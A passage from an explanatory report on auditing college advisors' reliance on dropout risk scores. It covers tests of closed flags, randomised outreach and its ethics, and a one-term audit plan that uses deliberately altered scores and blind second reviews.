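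Flags that an advisor closes without contacting the student are less affected, because the advisor's help can't have changed what happened next. Grimon and Mills used this idea in their main test of the teams' judgement. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score. The agency investigated neither group, so the researchers attribute the difference to better choices about which children not to investigate. The evidence is suggestive, since the result is significant only at the 10% level.

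A college could check its closed flags in the same way. Suppose 34% of flagged students would leave if they got no help, and advisors close 200 flags without contacting the students. If the advisors chose at random, about 68 of those students would leave. If fewer than 55 left, that would be good evidence that the advisors were choosing well, provided that the closed flags had scores similar to the rest. The 34% is hard to estimate, because a college that has been helping flagged students for years no longer knows how many would leave without help.

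### What randomised outreach could show

Randomised outreach would supply that number. Suppose the office has 800 flagged students and time for extra meetings with 400. It selects those 400 at random, and the others keep the ordinary service. The share of the second group who leave is the departure rate without extra help, and the difference between the two groups' rates estimates the effect of the meetings. If 34% leave under the ordinary service, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 25%. The college could also retrain its model on the students who did not get the extra meetings, so that it does not learn to treat students who stayed because of the meetings as low risk.

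The objection is that the college would be withholding help from students it believes to be in trouble. *Does intensive coaching reduce school dropout?* reports a randomised trial in which a year of coaching cut dropout among students aged 16 to 20 from 17% to 10%, with the largest effect among those most likely to drop out. For every 100 students without a coach, about seven dropped out who would have stayed with one. If the college had been able to coach everyone, that harm would have been hard to justify for the sake of what the trial found.

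Nobody knows beforehand which programmes will work. *Experimenting with dropout prevention policies* (Bolhaar, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2019) reports no significant fall in dropout in three randomised trials at Dutch vocational colleges. The colleges designed these fairly light programmes themselves. One was meant to match students better with their subject, and another to involve parents.

The objection is weakest when there isn't enough help for everyone. If the office can meet only 400 students, another 400 will go without under any system, and a lottery changes only which students those are. The lottery still has a drawback, because advisors might have picked the students who would benefit most. A college can reduce this drawback by helping urgent cases at once, outside the lottery, and it should never withhold ordinary advising from anyone.

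### A one-term audit for ten advisors

A college with ten advisors can't run every test above, but it can combine several. Assume that each advisor has 400 students and 80 flags, as Martin does, and that a full file check takes 15 minutes.

| Weeks | Task | Cases | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Closed files, some with altered scores | 200 reviews, 40 of them with an altered score | A shift of about 25 percentage points towards the altered score |
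| 4–10 | First view, then score, on a mixed list of current students | 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | Share of flagged cases where advisors change their decision, to within 10 points |
| 6–11 | Blind second review by a colleague | 100 files from the mixed list | Share of agreement, to within 10 points |
| 12 | Two readers check notes on accepted flags | 100 notes | Share with a reason beyond the score, to within 10 points |
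| 13 | Review times and overrides from the log | All 800 flags | Unusual patterns to follow up |

In the first two weeks, an analyst prepares 20 closed files and divides them into five sets of four. Each of ten advisors reviews all 20 files, with the scores in one set changed to wrong ones. Each set is changed for two advisors, so every file gets two reviews with a wrong score and eight with the original. The analyst compares how often advisors made the decision suggested by the wrong score when they saw that score and when they saw the original. If they made it in 55% of reviews with the wrong score and 30% with the original, the audit would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would find an effect as large as the one on inexperienced readers of brain scans, but would probably miss one the size of the nine-point gap in Allegheny County.

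Each advisor sees only four altered scores, which is too few to judge individuals. An advisor who catches two of the four could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The college should tell advisors that some scores will be wrong and that it will report results only for the office as a whole, so that they have one less reason to fake careful answers.

For the mixed list, each advisor gets ten flagged and ten unflagged students. The software reveals the score as soon as the advisor records a decision. Flagged students then get the usual follow-up, so nobody misses out on help. The second reviewer takes five flagged and five unflagged files from each advisor.

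Each advisor spends five hours on the closed files, two and a half on the unflagged students, and two and a half on the second reviews. That is ten hours per advisor and 100 for the office, plus the analyst's time and about five hours for each person reading notes. If this is too much, the closed-file task is the one to keep, because it is the only one where the college knows which scores are wrong.

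The college should decide in advance what result would prompt a change. The ICO expects organisations to document their sample sizes, targets and tolerances, and to report the results to senior management. For example, the college might agree that if wrong scores shift decisions by 25 points or more, the software will hide every score until the advisor has recorded an initial judgement. It could then repeat the closed-file test with 20 new files the following term. By then it will also know how many students came back after advisors closed their flags without contacting them.
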